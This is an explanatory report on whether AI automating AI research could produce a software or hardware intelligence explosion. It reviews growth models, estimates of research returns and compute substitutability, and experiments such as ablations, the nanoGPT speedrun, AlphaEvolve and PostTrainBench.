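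Studies that cover longer periods tend to find higher values of σ. Charles Jones has suggested that a sudden influx of workers can't do much with existing equipment, but that over the years industry invents methods that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. Davidson thinks fast AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. That is possible, but a company with a fixed stock of chips can change only how it uses them, while a factory that reorganises can usually buy different machines.

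Finally, Davidson finds the low caps hard to believe. At σ = 0.5, trillions of researchers far more intelligent than any person could only double the speed of progress. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, he considers a cap below 10 implausible and doubts any cap below about 30. This puts σ between 0.83 and 1. The range is based on judgement rather than measurement, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low cap.

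He argues that in that range the bottleneck would make little difference until labour had grown about 100,000-fold, but the formula gives a large difference at about a thousandfold. A company would reach that level by replacing a few thousand people with a few million automated researchers. Its research effort would then rise 32-fold at σ = 1 but only tenfold at σ = 0.83.

Davidson very tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines this as effective training compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. That is nearly 17 doublings, so a large burst of progress could easily fall short of his definition.

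### Chips to run the researchers

Automated researchers also need inference compute, and they need people until AI can do all of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the CES function to research tasks, some of which only people can do. Its main value for σ between tasks is 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the formula implies that unlimited inference compute raises research output to at most about six times what the people could produce alone. If AI can do 90 per cent of them, the limit is about 370 times.

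Acceleration can last on a fixed stock of chips only if software becomes both more efficient and more capable. Efficiency gains let the same chips supply more automated labour, but the tasks left to people still limit progress. More capable software can take over some of those tasks, but without efficiency gains this only spreads the same chips over more work. In Tadepalli's simulations, which drew each input from a range of plausible values, an explosion happened 49 per cent of the time. Slow gains in efficiency usually limited acceleration more than slow gains in capability did.

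This doesn't contradict Davidson's 10 to 40 per cent, because Tadepalli requires only that acceleration sustain itself, a condition that is easier to meet than a 100,000-fold gain within a year. He also leaves experimental compute out of the model and says the model therefore can't show whether a shortage of experiments would prevent an explosion.

### Solomonoff's model

A shortage of chips holds AI back only until there are more chips, and AI could help to design and make them. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, modelled this in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The cost of computing was then halving about every four years, thanks to the work of a few thousand scientists and engineers. Solomonoff reasoned that once AI systems had added as much research capacity as the whole human community, the cost would halve every two years instead. His equations are

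dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 · c

Here c is the size of the research community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on AI researchers, scaled so that one year of spending at R = 1 would buy a workforce equal to the human community at the starting price. The constant 0.173 makes the cost of computing power halve every four years as long as c stays at 1.

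Cheaper computing buys more researchers, and more researchers make computing cheaper. Together the equations give

dc/dt = 0.087 · (c² − 1) + R

Because the right-hand side grows with the square of c, the research community becomes infinite in finite time for any positive R. This takes about 4.6 years if R is 1, 11 years if it is 0.1 and 21.5 years if it is 0.01, so dividing R by 100 makes the time less than five times as long.

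Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would fail at some point, probably because computing couldn't keep getting cheaper at the same rate. Past progress had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he had only "faith" that undiscovered ones would follow. He still thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

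Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a simpler version in 1996, in which the AI researchers become faster instead of more numerous. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AI systems as able as people take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, which means infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

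### The time it takes to make a chip

Both versions assume that chips improve as fast as researchers can think. But after researchers finish a chip design, toolmakers may have to build new machines for it, and a factory has to install them, adjust them until enough of the chips work, and then mass-produce the chips. Thinking faster shortens the planning of these steps much more than the steps themselves.

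Suppose research takes 18 months of Yudkowsky's first two-year doubling and manufacturing takes the other six, and only the research speeds up. The first four doublings then take 24, 15, 10.5 and about 8 months. After four years, when speed becomes infinite on the original schedule, the chips are just short of their third doubling in speed. The doubling time levels off at six months, as Ord would expect of a loop with a minimum generation time.

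Power and capital are limits too. If computing per dollar improves faster than computing per watt, a constant budget buys chips that need more and more electricity, which requires new power plants and grid connections. A factory also has to be paid for before it makes its first chip. Solomonoff's R leaves all this out because it converts money directly into working researchers. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the wider economy, includes both software and hardware research, and lets users set how hard it is to expand capital quickly and how efficient hardware can eventually become.

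In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky later guessed that giving Intel's human engineers much faster computers would shorten an 18-month doubling to about 17 months, because computing power wasn't what limited them. Engineers who were themselves programs would benefit far more from faster computers, but they too would have to wait for the factory.

Growth that depends on new chips could still be fast. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite an estimate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that rate, chips less than a year old provide about 70 per cent of the total, so a better design could make up most of the stock within about a year of entering full production. But much of this growth came from companies spending more, and spending can't keep rising much faster than the economy forever.

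Forethought expects the chip design loop to begin with changes that don't require refitting existing factories, though producing enough of the new chips would still take many months. Unlike extra chips, faster chips would also shorten the sequential experiments that Trammell describes.

The hardware loops are slower than the software loop but may be more likely to accelerate. Forethought gives the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of accelerating by itself once AI does all the work in it, the chip design loop about 65 per cent, and the chip production loop about 80 per cent. One reason is that each doubling of hardware research has historically led to about five doublings of computing per dollar, though the figure would be lower if it counted only the thinking. Another reason, specific to production, is that if robots can build everything a chip factory needs, including more robots,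 then twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate.

These rough odds leave out regulation and war, and they cover whether growth speeds up, not how fast it starts. In Forethought's gradual scenario, AI progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace, and doubling times shrink to months or less only later.

### Loops that accelerate only together

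Suppose software and hardware each have an r of 0.6, so that doubling cumulative research effort makes each about 1.5 times as good. If only software improves, the automated workforce grows about 1.5-fold, which is less than the doubling of effort, so progress keeps slowing. If both improve, there is 1.5 times as much computing power, and each unit of it runs 1.5 times as many researchers. The workforce then grows about 2.3-fold, which is more than the doubling of effort, so progress accelerates. In this simple case, progress accelerates if the two values of r add up to more than 1.

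Here labour is the only input to research. The result changes if experiments also need compute, σ is below 1, and better software doesn't reduce the compute each experiment needs. Research effort can then grow only as fast as hardware, so hardware needs an r above 1 by itself, and the pair in the example would fizzle out. But if hardware's r stays near its historical value, the chip loops could accelerate and speed up software too, though only as fast as factories can make chips.

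Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the analysis to a network of sectors in which research in one makes research in others more productive. They add an economic loop, in which AI raises output and part of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive (faster than exponential) if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

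In the simplest case, AI has to take over only 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector to bring on explosive growth. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to that outcome as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because diminishing returns have been much milder in hardware.

A rough calculation suggests why so little automation might be enough. Suppose AI does a share *a* of research tasks and σ between tasks is 1. Each doubling of AI labour then produces *a* doublings of research effort. If r is 1 for software and 5 for hardware, this effort produces 6*a* doublings of AI labour. That is more than one doubling once *a* passes about 17 per cent, even without counting any research funded by extra output.

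The assumption that σ is 1 matters a great deal here, because it means that work only people can do never becomes a hard limit. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, AI that could do 13 per cent of research tasks would raise research output by at most a factor of 1.4, however many chips it ran on. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but find that explosive growth can still happen if the share of research tasks that AI can do rises quickly enough.

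Just above the threshold, growth might still take many decades to become explosive. In one simple simulation, which ignores bottlenecks and assumes that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, growth becomes mathematically infinite within six years.

The loops can also span more than one company. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations that share improvements, and finds that the group can amplify its own progress even when no single member could. So an AI developer whose software gains were fading might still be part of an accelerating system if its models helped chip companies design better hardware that it could then buy.

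## Estimates from historical data

The growth models do not determine the values of r, the returns to research effort, and σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. Researchers have estimated both from the history of AI and other software. Most estimates of r are near 1 or somewhat above it, but the estimates of σ differ so much that they support opposite conclusions.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

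Researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. In the standard growth equation, this ratio equals r if both grow steadily.

Researchers usually measure software quality by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, Tadepalli uses an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which means software quality doubled in that time. Their 95 per cent interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Even with perfect records of research effort, r would therefore be uncertain by a factor of about three.

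Nobody has counted the hours people spent improving language models, so researchers use rough measures of effort, such as the number of published papers or company staff.

### Chess engines and three fields of AI

The best records come from computer chess. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) used data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers regularly publish tests of its playing strength, along with figures for how much stronger it gets on a faster computer. Researchers can use these to calculate how much extra computing power would have produced the same gain as better code. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, such frequent measurements are rare in software research.

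Erdil and colleagues estimated r for chess at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Tadepalli converts this into a 95 per cent interval of 0.53 to 1.12. If chess programs did all the research on chess programs, progress would probably slow down, though the interval doesn't exclude acceleration. But chess is a narrow task, and the result may not hold for AI research in general.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three fields much closer to the question: computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and language models. It measures research effort by the number of papers published in each field. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 1.26 for vision and 1.89 for language. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07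 to 3.21 for language, so only the interval for language excludes 1.

These data are much poorer than those for chess. Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume that progress was steady. They consider the evidence for this assumption weak, and suggest that progress may have sped up when companies began training models to reason at length before answering.

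The intervals also depend on the assumption that the number of papers in a field tracks the effort that improved it. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip some layers of a network. This idea drew heavily on work in computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the research behind it. Counting every vision paper would be no better, because most have nothing to do with language models.

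Other estimates are similar. Davidson and Houlden use 1.2 in their forecasting model, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. These shouldn't count as independent confirmation, since several draw on the same measurements of progress in vision and language.

### Growth in compute

These estimates may be too high, mainly because compute grew throughout the period. Some of the progress that researchers credit to human effort may have come from having more chips for experiments.

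According to Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's staff doubled about 1.23 times a year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and its spending on compute doubled about 1.88 times a year. They estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about 1.59 times a year. If staff are the only research input, r is 1.59 / 1.23, or about 1.29.

To count compute as well, Ho and Whitfill weight each input by its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which makes compute's share 59 per cent. That share rises to about 75 per cent if they count only research staff, include those staff's equity and define research spending more broadly. They settle on about two thirds. With this weighting, research effort doubled 1.66 times a year, and r falls from above 1 to about 0.96 (1.59 / 1.66).

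Even the lower figure is for a company whose compute was growing. On a fixed stock of chips, only the labour input could rise. If σ is 1 and better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need, doubling labour does only a third as much as doubling both inputs. Ho and Whitfill point out that all their estimates of r would then have to be divided by three, putting them below 1. The estimate for language would fall to 0.63, and even the top of its interval would barely exceed 1. But if better software reduces the compute needed for experiments as fast as it reduces the compute needed to run automated researchers, as Davidson argues it might, the estimates don't have to be divided by three.

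A separate problem is that some software improvements depend on scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. Suppose software quality doubled ten times while research effort doubled seven times, making r about 1.4. If six of the ten software doublings depended on growing training runs, a company with a fixed stock of chips would have seen only the other four, and its r would have been about 0.6.

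Davidson adds that growing compute may have kept ideas easy to find. Whenever training runs reached a new size, researchers could look for algorithms suited to that size, and nobody had yet found the easy ones. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have to keep searching at sizes already explored.

### Reasons r could be higher

Other errors make the estimates too low. Most estimates cover only pretraining, so they miss gains from later training and from better tools around the model. If these gains added one doubling for every two from pretraining, r would be 50 per cent higher than estimated.

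The usual measures may also overstate how fast past research effort grew. Companies such as OpenAI have expanded very fast, but they also use ideas from universities, where Ho and Whitfill think staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Slower growth in effort means a higher r for the same software progress.

Tadepalli reports that the staff of leading AI companies has more than doubled each year, while research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by about 23 per cent a year. His main estimate of software progress is about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing the growth rate of software by that of the leading companies' staff gives an r of about 1.07, but dividing it by that of the whole sector's staff gives about 4.4. The right figure depends on how much of the leading companies' progress comes from work done elsewhere in the sector.

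These errors bias the estimates in different directions, and nobody knows their sizes well enough to say whether they cancel out. For estimating progress on a fixed stock of chips, though, the error from growth in compute is the hardest to correct. Better records could show how many people contributed to a field or how much post-training added, but not what leading AI researchers would have achieved without more chips, because compute grew throughout the period these estimates cover.

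### Four companies' spending on people and chips

A direct estimate of σ would show how far researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024.

The method relies on compute having become much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If σ is high, companies minimizing costs should have responded by using much more compute per employee. If σ is low, compute per employee should have changed little.

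Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a business data company whose figures don't separate researchers from other staff. They used the cost of renting chips as the price of compute. For wages, they used financial statements from DeepMind and OpenAI where they could, and filled the gaps from sources such as job postings and salary websites. They assumed that AI systems did no research before 2025.

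Experimental compute was the hardest to measure. Whitfill and Wu estimated each company's training compute from its published models. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The true ratio may well have been higher, since Denain and Wu later found that final training runs use only a minority of research compute. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ if it was off by the same factor every year, but it would if the true ratio changed over time.

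Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When they counted raw compute as the research input, σ was 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. When they instead counted near-frontier experiments, which are about as large as the company's main training runs, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are no use without extra experiments.

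Both results reflect a fall in the share of spending that went to wages. Raw compute became cheaper, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if compute could easily replace people. But training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as they would if people couldn't replace experiments.

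Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

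The last row deals with the possibility that something else, such as a general rise in researchers' productivity, raised both wages and the use of compute. Whitfill and Wu replaced the companies' wages with the wages of skilled workers in the same area, which shouldn't affect how an AI company does its research, and the results hardly changed.

They describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 estimate is an important exception because it is below 1. If labour and compute have equal weight, a value of 0.89 caps research effort at roughly 300 times its starting level. That cap is high but would still eventually stop progress from accelerating. The estimate is close enough to 1 that the true value could be above or below 1.

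The raw-compute version has somewhat better data, but Whitfill and Wu found a sign that it is flawed. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis shouldn't change σ, yet doing so lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero.

The near-frontier version has a different weakness. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute throughout, so the number of full-size experiments a company could run is the same in every year of their data. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the number really changed. In effect, they tested whether companies with training runs of a given size employed fewer people when wages rose relative to the price of compute. The companies didn't, but they were growing so fast that they might have kept hiring even if compute could have replaced some of their staff.

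### Better algorithms and near-frontier experiments

If research depends on near-frontier experiments, better algorithms don't remove the bottleneck by themselves. Suppose a company has enough experimental compute for 10 runs as large as its main training run. If it discovers an algorithm that needs half as much compute to produce an equally good model, it could run 20 experiments on models as good as its current best.

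But the company will also use the new algorithm in its next main training run, which will produce a better model with the same chips. An experiment on a model that good takes as much compute as a full-size experiment took before, so the company is back to ten experiments.

An AI lab could run more experiments by keeping its best model as it is and looking for ways to run AI of the same ability with less computing power. Every gain would give it more automated researchers as well as more experiments. But the automated researchers wouldn't become more capable, so people would have to keep doing any work they couldn't do.

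### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli's model separates these two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. In the standard growth equation, enough mediocre researchers can always match a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

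In his model, capability and efficiency have separate returns to research effort. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns measure how quickly AI takes over tasks that only people could do before. They are the number of times maximum research output doubles for the same increase in effort, where the maximum is what people and AI could produce together with unlimited inference compute. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1, and in the long run the lower one determines how strongly it accelerates.

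Making AI more efficient doesn't remove the need for it to become more capable, because research still has to wait for people to do the tasks AI can't. Greater capability isn't enough without greater efficiency either. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers and has enough chips for AI to do the work of another 1,000. If AI learns to do every task but becomes no more efficient, the company still has the equivalent of only 2,000 researchers. They can divide the work better than before, but progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find and the workforce has stopped growing.

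### Tadepalli's estimates

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, which is about 2.5-fold, and that research labour grows at 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold. This gives

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the falling price of running openly available models that reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The efficiency of these models improved 3.2-fold a year, excluding the effect of better hardware. The other half is split equally among three estimates of training efficiency. Two of them, for language models and computer vision, are close to the average. The third covers only improvements that don't depend on scale, and is 0.09 a year.

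Excluding that low estimate would raise the average to about 1.08 and efficiency returns to about 1.26. Using it alone would put efficiency returns at about 0.1, far too low for an explosion. So the result depends heavily on how much past progress would have been possible without growing compute.

To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli uses the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software and the rest to more training compute.

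He then has to convert longer time horizons into a share of research tasks. From the times people took on METR's tasks, he estimates that the hours of work in tasks longer than a given length fall by about 60 per cent each time that length doubles. Each doubling of the time horizon would therefore let AI take over about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. This corresponds to an exponent of 1.31. With a σ of 0.61 between tasks,

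capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5.

Tadepalli's own figure is 3.45, presumably from less rounded inputs. Dividing by 1 − σ accounts for how much human-only tasks hold back the rest. When tasks can partly replace one another, even a small reduction in the human share substantially raises the limit on research output.

The exponent comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours, while real research projects can take months. METR's tasks also have clearer goals than most research and are scored automatically. But even the lowest exponent Tadepalli considers, 0.52, would still give capability returns of about 1.4 if his other figures are right.

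### Why 49 per cent is not a probability

Tadepalli's simulations drew the uncertain inputs 200,000 times. Efficiency returns had a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52 and were above 1 in 56 per cent of draws. Capability returns had a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22 and were above 1 in 85 per cent of draws. In 49 per cent of draws, both were above 1, which produced an explosion. Only efficiency returns were too low in 37 per cent, only capability returns in 7 per cent, and both in 7 per cent.

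Tadepalli doesn't call the 49 per cent a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The data are also too noisy for a precise probability, and they describe past AI development rather than the present. The datasets cover different periods, since his figures for research labour mostly start in late 2022, while the price data behind his main efficiency estimate run from April 2024 to November 2025.

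His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens in the model, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. An explosion happened in none of the draws where efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range, and in 85 per cent of those where it was in the fastest fifth.

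By comparison, how fast time horizons grow makes almost no difference. Chan and colleagues estimate that they have doubled about every three months since 2024, while Tadepalli uses a doubling time of 131 days. The faster rate would raise capability returns to about 5 but leave efficiency returns at 1.07. Large gains in the length of tasks AI can do are therefore weak evidence that progress could keep accelerating without more chips.

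The model does not account for shortages of training or experimental compute, so an explosion in one of its draws might still stall for lack of either. If Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate is right, many of these explosions would stall.

Other omissions could make an explosion more likely or change how it unfolds. If AI became better than any person at choosing which ideas to pursue, this would appear in the model only as higher efficiency on that task. Tadepalli also assumes that people always have some tasks left, so the model doesn't apply after full automation, which some experts expect within a few years.

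### The missing company data

Estimates of r cluster close enough to 1 that reasonable changes in what researchers count can move them to either side. A software explosion would look very unlikely if most estimates were around 0.2, and diminishing returns would hardly be an obstacle if most were around 5. The historical record is therefore good evidence against confidently predicting or ruling out a software explosion, but it can't show which outcome is more likely on a fixed stock of chips.

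AI companies have records that could narrow the range of estimates. The most useful records would show how much compute each successive model needs to do the same research tasks equally well. Outsiders currently infer this from the prices of a few openly available models, and that estimate is the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's results. The records would have to separate the effects of better software from those of better chips, and show which improvements also help models trained with less compute.

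Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and automated researchers. Chan and colleagues say this data is needed for better estimates of r. Yearly figures would replace the fixed ratio in Whitfill and Wu's data and show whether the number of near-frontier experiments stayed the same. If that number fell sharply while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a σ near zero would be hard to defend.

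A list of research tasks would help estimate AI's capability. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its own model research and development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but has published only totals. With the full list of tasks and ratings, he could measure the share of work that AI does instead of inferring it from time horizons.

Even complete records would describe companies whose compute was growing. Companies could learn more by comparing research teams that did similar work with different amounts of compute, but managers probably give more chips to the teams and ideas they consider most promising. Ho and Whitfill therefore suggest assigning compute budgets to researchers at random and measuring how much progress each group makes.

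## Experiments with fixed or scarce computing power

Software and compute improved together in the historical data, but experiments can separate their effects. Researchers can train models with old and new methods on the same amount of compute, or give people or AI agents a fixed set of chips and measure how much they can improve the software. Most of these experiments use small models because large training runs cost too much to repeat.

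### Taking a decade of improvements back out

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated the sources of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). In tests called ablations, they replaced components of a small modern language model with older versions and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. The components included the optimiser, which adjusts the model's internal numbers during training, and the method for representing word order.

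Most of the newer components individually made training less than twice as efficient, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer, gives a factor of 21.7, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only a 7.9-fold gain from all the changes together. They didn't test some other changes, such as better data, but estimated from published work that these added less than another factor of ten. They could therefore explain a total gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

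### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the rest came from improvements whose benefit depends on scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. But the later transformer improvements they tested helped by about the same factor at every size.

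They then extended these curves to about 1.3×10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

| Improvement | Estimated gain in training efficiency at 2023 compute | Does the gain grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | No |
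| Total | about 3,360-fold | |

The two scale-dependent improvements make up 88 per cent of the total, counted in doublings. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The gap might come from better data, many small untested improvements, or errors in the curves.

Those errors could be large. Training a model with 29 million parameters on the usual amount of text takes about 10¹⁷ operations, so the table extends the curves roughly 100,000-fold. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, and a well-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. Although the exact multipliers are much less certain, Gundlach and colleagues found that scale-dependent improvements still made up most of the total when they changed the difference between the two curves by 25 per cent either way.

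If the general picture is right, part of what looks like progress in algorithms came from chips. On these estimates, the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 levels of compute and more than 350 times as efficient at 2023 levels, a gain that required no change to the transformer itself. On a fixed stock of chips, this kind of gain would stop. The improvements that don't depend on scale amount to 2.6-fold in 11 years, or one doubling every eight years. This growth rate, about 0.09 a year, is the same as the lowest of the estimates that Tadepalli averaged.

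This figure is too pessimistic as a forecast, because a fixed stock of chips may still be large. If an AI system discovered a design that was as big an advance as the transformer, its developer could use it at full scale on its existing chips and immediately get the full gain at that scale. It would miss only the extra gain from ever larger training runs. Progress would then probably come in occasional jumps.

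The bigger difficulty is finding such designs with small tests. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might do worse in small tests but better in large ones, so researchers who can run only small tests would discard them.

Companies could also mistake growth in compute for a series of discoveries. Suppose a developer trains larger and larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its algorithms become 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but stay about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

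### Other methods and better data

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted well-known methods into those that should help at any scale and those that should help mainly with a lot of compute, then trained a small open-source language model at two sizes. Together, the any-scale methods made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and had little net effect on the larger one. This trend fits the prediction that they help more at larger scales, but the experiment did not reach a scale at which they brought any benefit.

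The two teams disagree about mixture-of-experts models. Sanderson and colleagues class them as compute-dependent, while Gundlach and colleagues use a constant twofold gain from the literature. If Sanderson and colleagues are right, even less of the historical gain was available without more compute.

Better data may have mattered more than better model designs. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, reports an experiment that trained models on combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ training operations, the newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes 3.7 times. Measured jointly, the gain was about 15-fold over the six years. That is one doubling about every 18 months, slower than the doubling every 8.4 months that Ho, Besiroglu and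 colleagues had found.

This result is encouraging for software-only growth, since sorting text better takes no new chips. The article also cites Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could find better data by training on different selections and comparing the results. But most of the collections are selections from the same archive of web pages, which limits the gains from sorting them again. Models can also write new training text, but the experiment didn't test this. Careful selection may help small models more than large ones, because large models can also learn from mediocre text.

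### A training race on eight chips

The longest record of people improving software on fixed hardware comes from a public contest, the nanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model starts out the same size as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds. METR (2026) classified these records and found that techniques taken straight from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted techniques another 3.0 times, and ideas that contestants invented another 1.6 times. Many of the useful changes were simple. For example, one contestant got a 30 per cent speed-up by switching to a newly released library.

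Progress has slowed a great deal. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the training time had fallen to three minutes by January 2025 and stayed near there until July. Training speed therefore doubled almost four times in the first eight months and about once in the next fourteen. *modded nanoGPT WR* describes how, by May 2026, djdumpling (2026) and two other students needed dozens of failed experiments to find a change that saved 0.6 seconds and set a record of 81.2 seconds. In June, Wang (2026) reported that Recursive, which uses AI to improve AI, had cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

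The later rate, a doubling in a little over a year, is a better guide to what researchers could discover on fixed hardware than the early rate, because contestants were at first mostly catching up with published work. It is fairly close to the 18 months in the data experiment. According to two analyses METR cites, the computation needed to train a model like GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year since 2019. These three figures suggest that, for small models at a fixed budget, software efficiency has recently doubled roughly every 12 to 18 months.

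Some better-known figures also reflect cheaper hardware. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73, or roughly 2.5-fold a year, but the later run used much newer chips. The chips stay the same in the contest, and *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* estimates that most of the time saved there came from doing fewer calculations rather than from keeping the chips busier.

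The contest limits only the run that counts for the record, though, and contestants can use as many chips as they like for the experiments beforehand. The results therefore show how much people can improve a training run of a given size, but not how much progress they can make with a fixed research budget.

### Gemini models that speed up Gemini's training

AlphaEvolve, a system built by Google DeepMind, uses Google's Gemini models to write many variations of a program. It runs and scores each one, then gives the best versions back to the models to improve further. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had made one part of Gemini's training code 23 per cent faster, which shortened training by 1 per cent, and had cut the engineering time for this kind of work from weeks to days. Google Cloud adds that a better way of scheduling jobs, also found with AlphaEvolve, frees an average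 of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide compute.

AlphaEvolve shows that AI can speed up the training of its own successors without new chips, but the gains are small. It made one piece of code 23 per cent faster, which cut training time by only 1 per cent. That code must therefore have taken up about 5 per cent of the total, and speeding it up further could never save more than that. Doubling the efficiency of training would take about 69 separate savings of 1 per cent each. Newer models can presumably find more of them, but the savings in code that engineers have already tuned must run out at some point.

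A 1 per cent saving does not make the next Gemini 1 per cent better at finding savings. For the self-improvement loop to sustain itself, the gains would have to be much larger or affect research ability much more directly.

### Ten hours on one chip

AlphaEvolve works on code with an obvious score, such as running time. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a broader research job. Each agent had ten hours, one H100 chip, internet access and a small language model that had only learned to continue text. It had to train the model to do well on one test, in an area such as mathematics, programming or medical advice, choosing its own methods and finding its own data. Pairing each of four models with each of seven tests made 28 tasks.

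| Small models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before any further training | 7.5% |
| Same models, with a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Official versions, trained by their developers | 51.1% |

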